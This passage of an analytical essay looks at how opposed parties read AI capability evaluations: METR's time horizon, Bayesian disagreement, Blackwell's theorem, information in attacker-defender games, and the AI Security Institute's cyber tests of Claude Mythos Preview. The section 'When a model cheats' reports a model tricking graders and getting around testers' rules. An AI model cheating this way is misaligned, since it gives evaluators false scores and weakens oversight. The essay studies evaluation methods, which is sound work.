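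Two parties can accept this definition and still disagree about how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. A hospital might have no use for a tool that works one time in ten, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts with it at no extra cost has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The parties can also disagree about background conditions, such as how much money to spend on each attempt.

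The definition also covers only what the model can do by itself. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it alone, but they leave such cases to another paper. Uplift trials measure this kind of ability, so a claim about uplift needs a definition that includes the user.

### Choosing a question and answering it

If values shape the definitions, a shared standard will reflect them too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this argument about a proposal from Morris and others for "levels" of AGI, meant to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They point out that the best standard for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. Whoever designs a standard for assessing risk has to decide which risks matter most, and someone worried about human extinction will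 design a different one from someone worried about harms that AI is already causing.

They also draw on research on how a common measure helps large institutions coordinate and automate their decisions. Less powerful groups sometimes resist by insisting that certain things can't be measured, because a number would make it easier to justify decisions against these groups.

Max Weber replied to this kind of argument in his 1904 essay on objectivity in social science. He accepted that researchers' values determine what they find worth studying, but argued that once they have chosen a question, a correct answer has to be correct even for someone who rejects those values. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, takes a similar view in The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, saying that METR picks the questions it considers most valuable for the world, "and then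 the answers are what they are".

Weber's reply works well for a single test. A campaigner may test for help with nerve agents because she wants to stop AI development, but her motive doesn't affect whether the model gives a correct synthesis. The reply also implies that evaluators with strong views should keep those views out of the scoring.

The choice of what to measure is harder to call neutral when it changes what happens next. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite university rankings and grain grades as cases where people came to organise their work around a measure. AI developers can do this directly by training a model on any task that a computer can grade. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores on METR's best-known measure. An evaluator's choice of question may therefore affect which abilities the next models have, even if the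 evaluator scores the answers fairly.

### METR's time horizon

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates a model by how long a task it can complete, where a task's length is the time that a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In its basic form, the curve is

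P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the probability of success, t is the time that a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. With a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, a model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

No single benchmark was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and put them on one scale based on how long they took people. The shortest took about a second and the longest many hours.

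Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and later that it had doubled every three to four months among recent models.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures general autonomy in technical work, and a long one doesn't by itself show that anyone could come to harm. To use it as a sign of danger, a reader has to add a threat model. METR's president, Chris Painter, described one to The Indian Express in which AI could do all the work of AI research, and each model might then build a better successor until the result far surpassed human intelligence. METR's researchers gave estimates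 from less than 1% to about 10% for the chance of such an "intelligence explosion" starting in 2026.

The Indian Express reports that techno-optimists have used METR's chart to argue that AGI is close, while people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence of coming catastrophe. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, presented the result to its "pro-growth" readers as a sign of surprisingly rapid progress, but doubted that companies would hand over their work because of it. The optimists and the worriers agree about the measurement and the trend but disagree about what a world with such models would be like, and METR's tasks provide no evidence about that.

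### Disputes about the measure

Some critics think the chart supports neither story. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar when unreliability is the main problem with these systems. He also argued that skill at software doesn't amount to general intelligence, and that few exponential trends last.

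On this curve, the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. With a β of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a 4-hour horizon at 80% and one of about 20 minutes at 98%. The last figure comes only from the assumed shape of the curve. To measure success rates as high as 99%, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, according to a list of limitations that one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR in January 2026.

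Much of what Marcus says is also acknowledged in that list. According to the list, a horizon of X hours doesn't mean that people can hand over tasks shorter than X hours, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people. Horizons differ between kinds of work, too. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If METR had started by measuring kitchen tasks, the chart would have been of little use to either the optimists or the worriers.

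The estimates are imprecise as well. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 the interval was 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, published by the newsletter Transformer, that METR's measurements of how long humans take to complete the tasks are too flawed to support any conclusion. For the largest group of tasks, METR had about three successful human attempts per task, and it recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, so most could earn more by working slowly, despite bonuses for speed. When METR compared similar participants with its own engineers on problems from its own code, the engineers were 5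 to 18 times faster. Witkin adds that the published confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for the uncertainty in the human times.

METR didn't comment on the article before Transformer published it, but its earlier writing contains a reply. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but the growth rate is still right. METR claimed in its original paper that its main prediction would hold even with a tenfold error. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, the models would be about two years behind where the chart puts them.

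Witkin answers that the error probably grows with the length of the task, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. He is right that this would make the true trend slower, and we can estimate by how much from his example of a task recorded as five hours that an expert could do in one. If the recorded time is correct for one-minute tasks and the error grows steadily from there, a recorded rise from one minute to five hours (8.2 doublings) would be a true rise from one minute to one hour (5.9 doublings). A doubling time of seven months would become just under ten. That is a large correction, but the trend would still be exponential, so it doesn't support Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark.

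The January list makes a similar argument from the very wide range of task lengths, but concedes that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. It also mentions choices that shortened the horizons. For example, METR ignored failed human attempts, and counting them would have lengthened the recorded times. The evidence therefore supports fast growth on well-defined software tasks much better than it supports any model's exact horizon.

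### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a bigger gap than the one between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. That is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The two larger figures are far beyond the length of most of METR's tasks, so they depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

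A software company would want METR to count a cheating attempt as a failure, since the company needs working code and a model that tricks the grader hasn't produced any. Someone worried about AI escaping its operators' control might see the same attempt as a more alarming kind of success, because the model got around its testers' rules. Harding and Sharadin's definition suggests leaving such attempts out, because a model that cheats hasn't really tried to do the task, and its score is weak evidence of how it would have done if it had tried.

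None of these rules is a mistake, and METR couldn't settle which to use by improving its statistics. METR published all three figures, so each reader can pick the one that fits their question, but a newspaper that prints only one makes that choice for its readers.

### Sound science for every side

Publishing several figures helps readers who want to know what a model can do, but it may not help them agree. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research often gives each side of a political dispute its own sound, relevant facts. His examples include climate change, nuclear waste and genetically modified food. Plant geneticists and ecologists study different things about a modified crop, and each discipline's questions tend to suit one side's view of what matters. Scientists in both fields can do excellent work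 without settling whether farmers should grow the crop. Sarewitz concluded that people have to address their conflict of values openly, through politics, before science can help much.

This is a stronger objection than the claim that values influence the choice of question. Weber can grant that claim and still say that each answer is correct. Sarewitz can agree with him and still object that correct answers to different questions need not bring people closer to agreement.

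In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Sceptics cited the trial as evidence that AI coding was mostly hype, while others cited METR's time horizon as evidence of the opposite. The two results are compatible, because the trial measured how fast people work with AI and the time horizon measures which tasks a model can complete alone.

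Each camp has since gained more measures to choose from. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI achieves a given improvement more cheaply than people do. METR tested six models on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, allowing each up to $10,000 per run. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, much less striking than a 16-hour time horizon. In November 2026, METR also estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that the world was running out of time. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter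 tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

But more research can narrow a dispute when both sides keep to one question. METR repeated its study of developers and estimated in 2026 that AI tools now probably made them about 20% faster. That gave anyone who had relied on the earlier finding of a 19% slowdown a reason to change their mind. Naam's argument is similarly useful because he compares the forecast length of tasks a model can do with the reported length of tasks it did. Sarewitz's objection is most serious when the parties can switch questions whenever an answer disappoints them.

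METR has tried to bring its measure closer to real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, covers public models. Citing a report in The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR also added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

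These tasks address the complaint that METR only tests work whose results can be checked, and they make the measure more representative of real work. They also make it harder for opposed parties to accept the same scores. A developer and a campaigner will both accept a computer's check of whether a program passes its tests. But whether an evaluation is useful depends on what someone wants to use it for, and in this case METR's employees made that judgment.

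## Different beliefs, different costs and opposed interests

Parties who agree on what to measure and how to score it can still differ in three ways. They may start with different beliefs about how likely a model is to be dangerous. They may expect different costs from a mistake. Or their interests may conflict, so that one gains when the other loses. A developer and a campaigner usually differ in their beliefs and costs, but both want to prevent a pandemic. A hacker and the security team trying to stop him may agree about every fact and still want opposite outcomes.

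### Different beliefs

The test in the earlier example flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so anyone who accepts those error rates should multiply their odds that a model is dangerous by 8 after each flag. Suppose a developer initially puts the probability of danger at 1%, a campaigner puts it at 30%, and three independent tests of this kind all flag the model.

| | Developer | Campaigner | Gap in percentage points |
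|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| After one flag | 7% | 77% | 70 |
| After two flags | 39% | 96% | 57 |
| After three flags | 84% | 99.5% | 16 |

The campaigner's odds were 42 times the developer's at the start, and that ratio stays the same after every flag. The gap between their percentages still more than doubles after the first flag, because a probability has little room to move near 0% or 100%. A journalist might misread the wider gap as a sign that the test had polarised the debate. More flags eventually bring the percentages together. The developer in the earlier example restricts a model when the probability of danger is above 75%, so the third flag would change its decision.

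The second and third flags count in full only if the tests' errors are independent. If all three tests drew on the same questions, and the answers were in the model's training data, the later flags might add no evidence, in which case the developer should stay at 7%.

Two people who accept the same error rates for an evaluation can't move in opposite directions on a single yes-or-no question, because the result multiplies both people's odds by the same number. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, cites a more general proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff for questions whose possible answers lie on one scale. Danenberg also shows, however, that people can move apart when there are two questions.

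Danenberg's example concerns economic and immigration policy, but its numbers also work for a model that may be dangerous in biology, cyber, both or neither. The campaigner gives "both" a probability of 3/8, each field alone 1/4, and "neither" 1/8, so her probability of danger in each field is 5/8. The developer swaps the probabilities of "both" and "neither", which makes its probability for each field 3/8. A study then finds that the two abilities always occur together, but doesn't establish whether this model has them. Both parties rule out danger in only one field. The campaigner's probability for each field rises to 3/4, and the developer's falls to 1/4.

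Neither has made a mistake, and more studies of the link between the two abilities would leave them disagreeing just as much. Testing the model itself in either field would give both a reason to revise their beliefs in the same direction. So when two camps disagree more after reading the same research, it is worth checking what the research measured before accusing anyone of bad faith.

### Disagreement about the test

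These results depend on the parties accepting the same error rates. Suppose the developer thinks the test flags half of harmless models, perhaps because general skill alone can trigger it. For the developer, a flag then has a likelihood ratio of 80/50, or 1.6. One flag raises the developer's probability that the model is dangerous from 1% to 1.6%, and three raise it to 4%. After three flags the campaigner, who still uses a ratio of 8, is at 99.5%. The developer would need ten independent flags to get past 50%.

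The parties could settle this by running the test on 20 models that both knew to be harmless. The campaigner would expect about 2 flags and the developer about 10. But suitable models are hard to find. Very old models are harmless, but they lack the general skill that the developer thinks is causing the false alarms. A fair trial would need harmless models that have this skill, and people disagree about which skilled models are harmless.

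Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that more data need not bring people to agree. In the usual theory, each person knows how often a signal appears if a claim is true and how often if it is false, so the long-run frequency reveals whether the claim is true. But if people are unsure of those frequencies, their doubt, however small, can take a form that leaves two of them far apart in their beliefs after unlimited shared evidence, even though each was almost certain of learning the truth.

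In a simplified version of the problem, there are three possibilities: (1) the model is dangerous, and tests flag it 80% of the time; (2) it is harmless, and the tests work properly and flag it 10% of the time; or (3) it is harmless, but the tests respond to its general skill and flag it 80% of the time anyway. The developer assigns these probabilities of 1%, 95% and 4%, and the campaigner assigns them 30%, 69% and 1%. After hundreds of tests, 80% of which flag the model, both rule out the second possibility. But the flag rate is the same under the first and third, so more testing of this kind can't distinguish them. The developer now puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 20% and the campaigner puts it at 97%, though both began at least 96% sure that the tests worked.

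Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue in every building in the country would make people suspect the instruments. A test for dangerous AI that flagged every model, even an old spam filter, would lose credibility in the same way.

Their result depends on what kind of doubt people have, so it doesn't show that shared evidence usually fails. People still come to agree in some cases where they consider large errors in their assumptions extremely unlikely. The economists also prove that when doubt is small, people's beliefs come close together for long periods, even if they later diverge. That may be enough for a decision about a model that its developer will replace within a year.

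### Different costs

Parties who weigh possible mistakes differently may want different decisions about the same model, but they can still agree that one test is better than another.

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when. Suppose someone takes the results of test 1 and blurs them, replacing each result at random by a rule that ignores whether the model is really dangerous. The blurred results are a "garbling" of test 1. In symbols, test 2 is a garbling of test 1 if

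P₂(z | x) = Σ K(z | y) × P₁(y | x), summed over y

where x is the truth about the model, y is a result of test 1, z is a result of test 2, and K gives the chance of replacing y with z. K doesn't depend on x, so the blurring adds no information about the model.

By Blackwell's theorem, test 2 is a garbling of test 1 if and only if, for every prior and every cost function c,

min E[c(x, a(y))] ≤ min E[c(x, b(z))]

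where a and b are rules for choosing an action from a result, and each party picks the rule with the lowest expected cost. In words, every decision-maker does at least as well with test 1, whatever it wants and whatever it believed beforehand. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a third equivalent condition, that anything a person could achieve with the noisier test is also achievable with the cleaner one.

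One direction of the proof is easy. Someone who has the clean result can always add the noise themselves and then act as they would have with the noisy one, so the clean result can't leave them worse off. For the other direction, which is harder, the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a geometric argument to show that if test 2 is not a garbling of test 1, a person would do better with test 2 for at least one decision.

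Suppose a careless clerk loses one in every four flags from the 80%/10% test. The reported results would then flag 60% of dangerous models and 7.5% of harmless ones. With 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, the loss to the health ministry from the earlier example would be 428 with the clerk's errors and 270 without them. The developer's loss would be 100 in both cases, because a single flag isn't enough to stop it from releasing a model and so it releases them all. It therefore has no reason to pay for a better clerk or to object to one.

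The theorem doesn't rank two tests when neither is a blurred copy of the other. A strict test might flag only 60% of dangerous models but just 1% of harmless ones. The developer would lose 67 with this test and the ministry would lose 369. The developer therefore prefers the strict test and the ministry prefers the original, though they agree about the error rates of both. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) reduces the comparison to the two error rates when a question has two possible answers, such as "dangerous or harmless?". One test is then better for everybody if its error curve is nowhere below the other's.

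Some common choices in evaluation meet Blackwell's condition. A verdict such as "below the threshold" is a garbling of the scores behind it, because anyone with the scores and the rule could work out the verdict. Likewise, the results of five attempts are a garbling of the results of ten attempts that include those five. A developer, a regulator and a campaigner who each had to act alone should therefore prefer the full scores to the verdict, and ten attempts to five, if the extra information were free.

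### Opposed interests

Blackwell's theorem applies to someone who decides alone. Such a person can ignore unhelpful information, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) note in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, but someone facing an opponent can't make the opponent ignore it.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave an early example of information that helps one person without helping people as a whole. In Hirshleifer (1971), *The Private and Social Value of Information*, everyone owns the same claims to next year's corn, 200 units if the year turns out one way and 80 if it turns out the other. People can trade the claims for each kind of year separately. A trader who secretly learns that the first kind is coming can sell his 80 claims for the second, which he knows are worthless, and use the money to raise his 200 units to 333. But if everyone learns the news at once, nobody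 will buy the worthless claims. Prices change, but everyone still ends up with 200 units.

In Hirshleifer's model, public information becomes useful when people can change what they produce. If they can choose between crops suited to different kinds of year, a public forecast leads them all to plant the right one. But a trader who alone knows the forecast makes more money by planting the crop he knows will fail and selling his claims to it at the old prices, before anyone finds out.

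Information can even leave everyone worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game in which two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If both make the same guess, each gets $2. If only one is right, that player gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player guesses the opposite of the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both guess correctly and each gets $2. Two AI companies could be in a similar position if both learned from an evaluation that a profitable but risky ability was within reach, and both rushed to build it.

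Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) show in *'I Don't Want to Know!'* that information can help almost any combination of players: all of them, only the one who receives it, or only the one who doesn't. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) find in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that a small increase in information can be harmful in practically every game, unless there are limits on how the information may change.

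In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, extra information given to one player can't hurt that player. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend a theorem by Pęski on when a change in information helps a player in every such game. Roughly, the change must make the player's own information less noisy, the opponent's noisier, or both. Publishing an evaluation result makes both players' information less noisy, so the theorem doesn't determine who will benefit. That depends on what each player can do with the result.

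### An attacker and a defender

Suppose there are two open-weight models, and only one can write working cyberattacks. An attacker has time to build on only one model, and a defender has time to prepare for attacks from only one. Harm occurs if the attacker picks the dangerous model and the defender has prepared for the other.

Without a test, the attacker and the defender both have to guess which model is dangerous. The attacker picks the dangerous model half the time, and half of those times the defender is guarding the wrong one, so the chance of harm is 1/4. If an evaluator publishes a perfect test, the attacker picks the dangerous model but the defender is guarding it, so the chance of harm is 0. If no defence is possible, only the attacker can use the result, and publication raises the chance of harm from 1/2 to 1.

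| Who knows the result | Chance of harm if guarding works | Chance of harm if guarding is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Only the defender | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the attacker | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

The two opponents agree completely about what the test shows, but they disagree about whether the evaluator should publish the result. When guarding works, the defender wants it published and the attacker would rather it weren't. When guarding is impossible, their preferences are reversed.

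Most defences stop only some attacks. Let g be the chance that a guard stops an attack from the model it covers. Without publication, the chance of harm is ½ × (1 − g/2). With publication, it is 1 − g, because both opponents choose the dangerous model. Publication therefore reduces harm only if g is above 2/3. A defence that stops half of all attacks is worth having, but it wouldn't justify publishing here.

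The attacker may also find out without help. If he is certain to, publication can only help, since it tells the defender what the attacker will learn anyway. If he has an even chance of finding out, publication reduces harm whenever g is above 40%. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), where the balance depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether others would discover the knowledge independently. They warn AI researchers against borrowing the rules of computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, but they argue that people can't assume the same about AI research.

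Telling only the defender is at least as good for the defender as any other arrangement in the table. With an imperfect guard, it makes the chance of harm ½ × (1 − g), half the chance with publication. But the more defenders an evaluator tells, the more likely an attacker is to find out too.

Defenders also have reason to hide their own plans. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies a defender who has too few guards to protect every target and chooses at random which ones to cover, and an attacker who may learn whether one target has a guard. In the example of the two models, suppose nobody has tested them but the attacker can see which one the defender has covered. He picks the other, and the chance of harm doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. An evaluator who publishes details of a developer's safeguards could help an attacker in the same way without revealing anything about the model's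 abilities.

### What an evaluator gives away

An evaluator can change the outcome of this game without being a player, by choosing whom to tell. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir call such an outsider a "maven" and describe the outcomes it could bring about just by passing on information. The attacker and the defender may therefore each try to influence what the evaluator publishes, even if neither could dispute its findings.

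Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a result revealing a new offensive technology could lead others to invest in weapons or hacking programmes. They compared this to the atomic bomb in the 1940s, when, some people have said, the most valuable secret was that the bomb was possible. On this view, publishing only a success rate can be dangerous, because other developers learn from it that the ability is achievable.

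They had separate worries about test materials. Someone could train a model on an evaluation's questions and so give it the abilities the evaluation was meant to detect. Elicitation methods, such as clever prompts or extra training, could help a criminal get more out of a similar model. A researcher who trains a model to be dangerous in order to study it creates something that others could steal or copy. The paper compares the most extreme cases to research that makes viruses more dangerous.

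A rival company that sees strong results before a launch may also rush to release its own model and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other promptly about unexpected alignment failures, where a model doesn't behave as its makers intended. For dangerous capabilities, they suggest reporting only that a model has passed certain thresholds, which developers could set high, and waiting until deployment to share more.

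A threshold report is a deliberate garbling of the scores. Any reader deciding alone would prefer the scores themselves, but readers who compete with each other may all be safer with less detail. Campaigners can reasonably complain that they can't check a threshold report, and that a developer can use the risk of misuse as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. The developer could partly answer this complaint by giving the full scores to a few outside reviewers, but that wouldn't help a campaigner who distrusted the reviewers.

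### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, one of the most widely read evaluations so far. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April. The company considered the model so dangerous that it launched Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million in which selected organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

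The first tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a challenge before April 2025. The second kind of test used a simulated network. In "The Last Ones", an attack on a company takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The Institute estimated that this would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

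Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching those systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The Institute also pointed out that its networks, like the one in the Kimi K3 test, were undefended. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Even the success rate on "The Last Ones" is uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

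The press took opposite messages from the same post. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, led with the Institute's uncertainty about well-defended systems and said Anthropic's claims were not yet settled. Both reported real findings. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* went further and presented it as a finding that the model can't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The Institute hadn't tested the model on any hardened networks, so the article treated missing evidence as a negative result.

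The evaluation was useful to Anthropic as outside support. The company had already restricted the model when the post appeared, so the published figures can't have been the reason. But Anthropic benefits commercially when people believe its models are powerful, and a government tester's result is harder to dismiss as marketing. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the Institute's analysis backed up Anthropic's claims.

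According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted that independence because they felt they needed someone to verify the claims, and the Institute's job was to assess the model's ability without judging Anthropic's motives. The Institute had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models. It expected that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, so it planned to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

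The Institute advised organisations with networks to protect to install security updates regularly, control access properly and keep good logs. They should have been doing these things already, so the advice doesn't by itself show that they relied on the evaluation. The result mattered more for how quickly they should act and how much they should spend. In Willison (2026), *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the writer Drew Breunig argues that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. He bases this on the finding that Mythos Preview kept getting further as the Institute let it process more text, up to a limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

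An undefended network full of weaknesses is limited evidence for that conclusion. Code that people have already checked thoroughly may have few flaws left to find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the model's findings on curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, consisted of one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

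Investors are closer to the traders in Hirshleifer's model. Someone who learned the Institute's results a day early could have bought or sold shares in security companies before prices changed. Any profit would have come from other investors, and the trade wouldn't have made any network safer. Once the results were public, investors could still use them productively, for example by funding better defences, just as Hirshleifer's farmers could plant a different crop.

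The post was probably of limited use to attackers. It gave success rates and numbers of steps but no working attacks, and criminals couldn't simply sign up for the model. In terms of the earlier example, the evaluator had named the dangerous model, but the attacker couldn't choose it, and defenders had time to prepare. The warning from Shevlane and colleagues still applied to anyone able to build a similar model, because they now knew it was possible. The Institute expected more models with these abilities.

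Epoch AI reviewed the wider dispute in June and found that some people arguing about Mythos Preview were talking about different things. Anthropic's claims covered both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. A sceptic who cited curl and an alarmed reader who cited "The Last Ones" could therefore both be right.

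Mythos Preview also had two versions. Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good and had caused no disaster. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched an early version of Mythos Preview, but not the stronger one that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners in April. In May, the Institute tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI attributes the "Cooling Tower" result to the version that the partners had, which implies that the Institute's April figures came from the weaker one. Anyone who used the April failure on "Cooling Tower" to judge the partners' model was therefore relying on a test of a weaker version.

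## Agreeing on a test before the result is known

When the AI Security Institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, readers could see which figures helped their side. Someone who dislikes a result can nearly always find a fault in the test, and nobody else can tell whether that person would have objected to the same fault if they had liked the result. Parties who accept a test before anyone runs it have to judge it without knowing whom it will help.

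In the earlier example, a developer who waits until the test flags its model can then decide that the test flags half of harmless models, and multiply its odds of danger by 1.6 instead of 8. If the developer publicly accepted the 10% false-alarm rate beforehand, it can still change its mind, but it has to explain why. The developer and the campaigner can agree on the error rates without agreeing on how likely danger is or what to do about it.

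### Conventions of proof

In *Bias and Values in Scientific Research* (2009) and *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013), the philosopher Torsten Wilholt explains how scientists with different values manage to rely on each other's work. Every research method strikes a balance between the reliability of its positive results, the reliability of its negative results, and the number of results it delivers for a given effort. Because of inductive risk, scientists with different values would choose different balances. Nobody can investigate the values of every colleague whose findings they use, so research communities set conventions, such as the 5% significance level. A reader who knows that a colleague followed the convention knows roughly how well the result is protected against error, whatever the colleague hoped to find.

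Wilholt treats it as bias when researchers break such a convention to get the result they prefer. One of his cases concerns bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that imitates the hormone oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies found it harmless after testing it on a strain of rat that barely reacts to oestrogen. Similarly, an evaluator who wanted a model to score low could give it too little time or no tools. To prevent this, opposed parties need a convention about elicitation as well as one about statistics, but they have hardly begun to write the one about elicitation.

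In *Inductive Risk and the Contexts of Communication*, Stephen John (2015) makes the related proposal that public scientific claims should meet a fixed standard of evidence, high enough that listeners have reason to accept them whatever their interests. A scientist who advises one client can consider what that client stands to lose from a mistake, but public claims reach many listeners with different stakes, most of whom the scientist will never meet.

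The health ministry in the earlier example restricts a model when the probability of danger is above 10%, and the developer restricts it above 75%. If an evaluator calls a model dangerous only when the probability is at least 95%, both can act when it does. But starting from a 10% prior, the probability is 47% after one flag, 88% after two independent flags and 98% after three. The evaluator would therefore not call the model dangerous until the third flag, although the ministry should have acted after the first. John's standard applies to public claims, so the evaluator could warn the ministry privately on weaker evidence. It could also publish the number of flags without calling the model dangerous.

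A fixed convention may still suit one side better, because it has to balance missed effects against false alarms. Suppose evaluators run an uplift trial with ten people in each group, about the size of Anthropic's virology trial, and report uplift only if the difference is significant at the 5% level, as a developer would prefer. If the model raises scores by 0.8 of a standard deviation, usually considered a large effect, the trial will miss it about 60% of the time. At the 20% level, which a campaigner would prefer, the trial would miss the effect only about a third of the time, but one trial in five would show a difference even if the model made none.

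Wilholt could reply that people can correct for a tilt they know about. A campaigner who knows that trials of this size miss most large effects can treat "no significant uplift" as weak evidence. She can't make that correction if the evaluator chose the standard after seeing the data. This reply holds if the convention covers both false positives and misses. If the parties fix only the significance level, whoever chooses the number of participants controls the rate of misses, and a developer could get a reassuring result by recruiting few people. To catch a large effect 80% of the time at the 5% level, evaluators need about 26 people per group, and the parties could write that number into their agreement.

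### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also accept a test for unrelated reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges on the same court may agree on which party should win, and on a modest rule that explains why, while disagreeing about the purpose of the law. If they had to settle their theories first, they might never decide a case. Sunstein also valued these agreements because they leave people room to change their moral views later.

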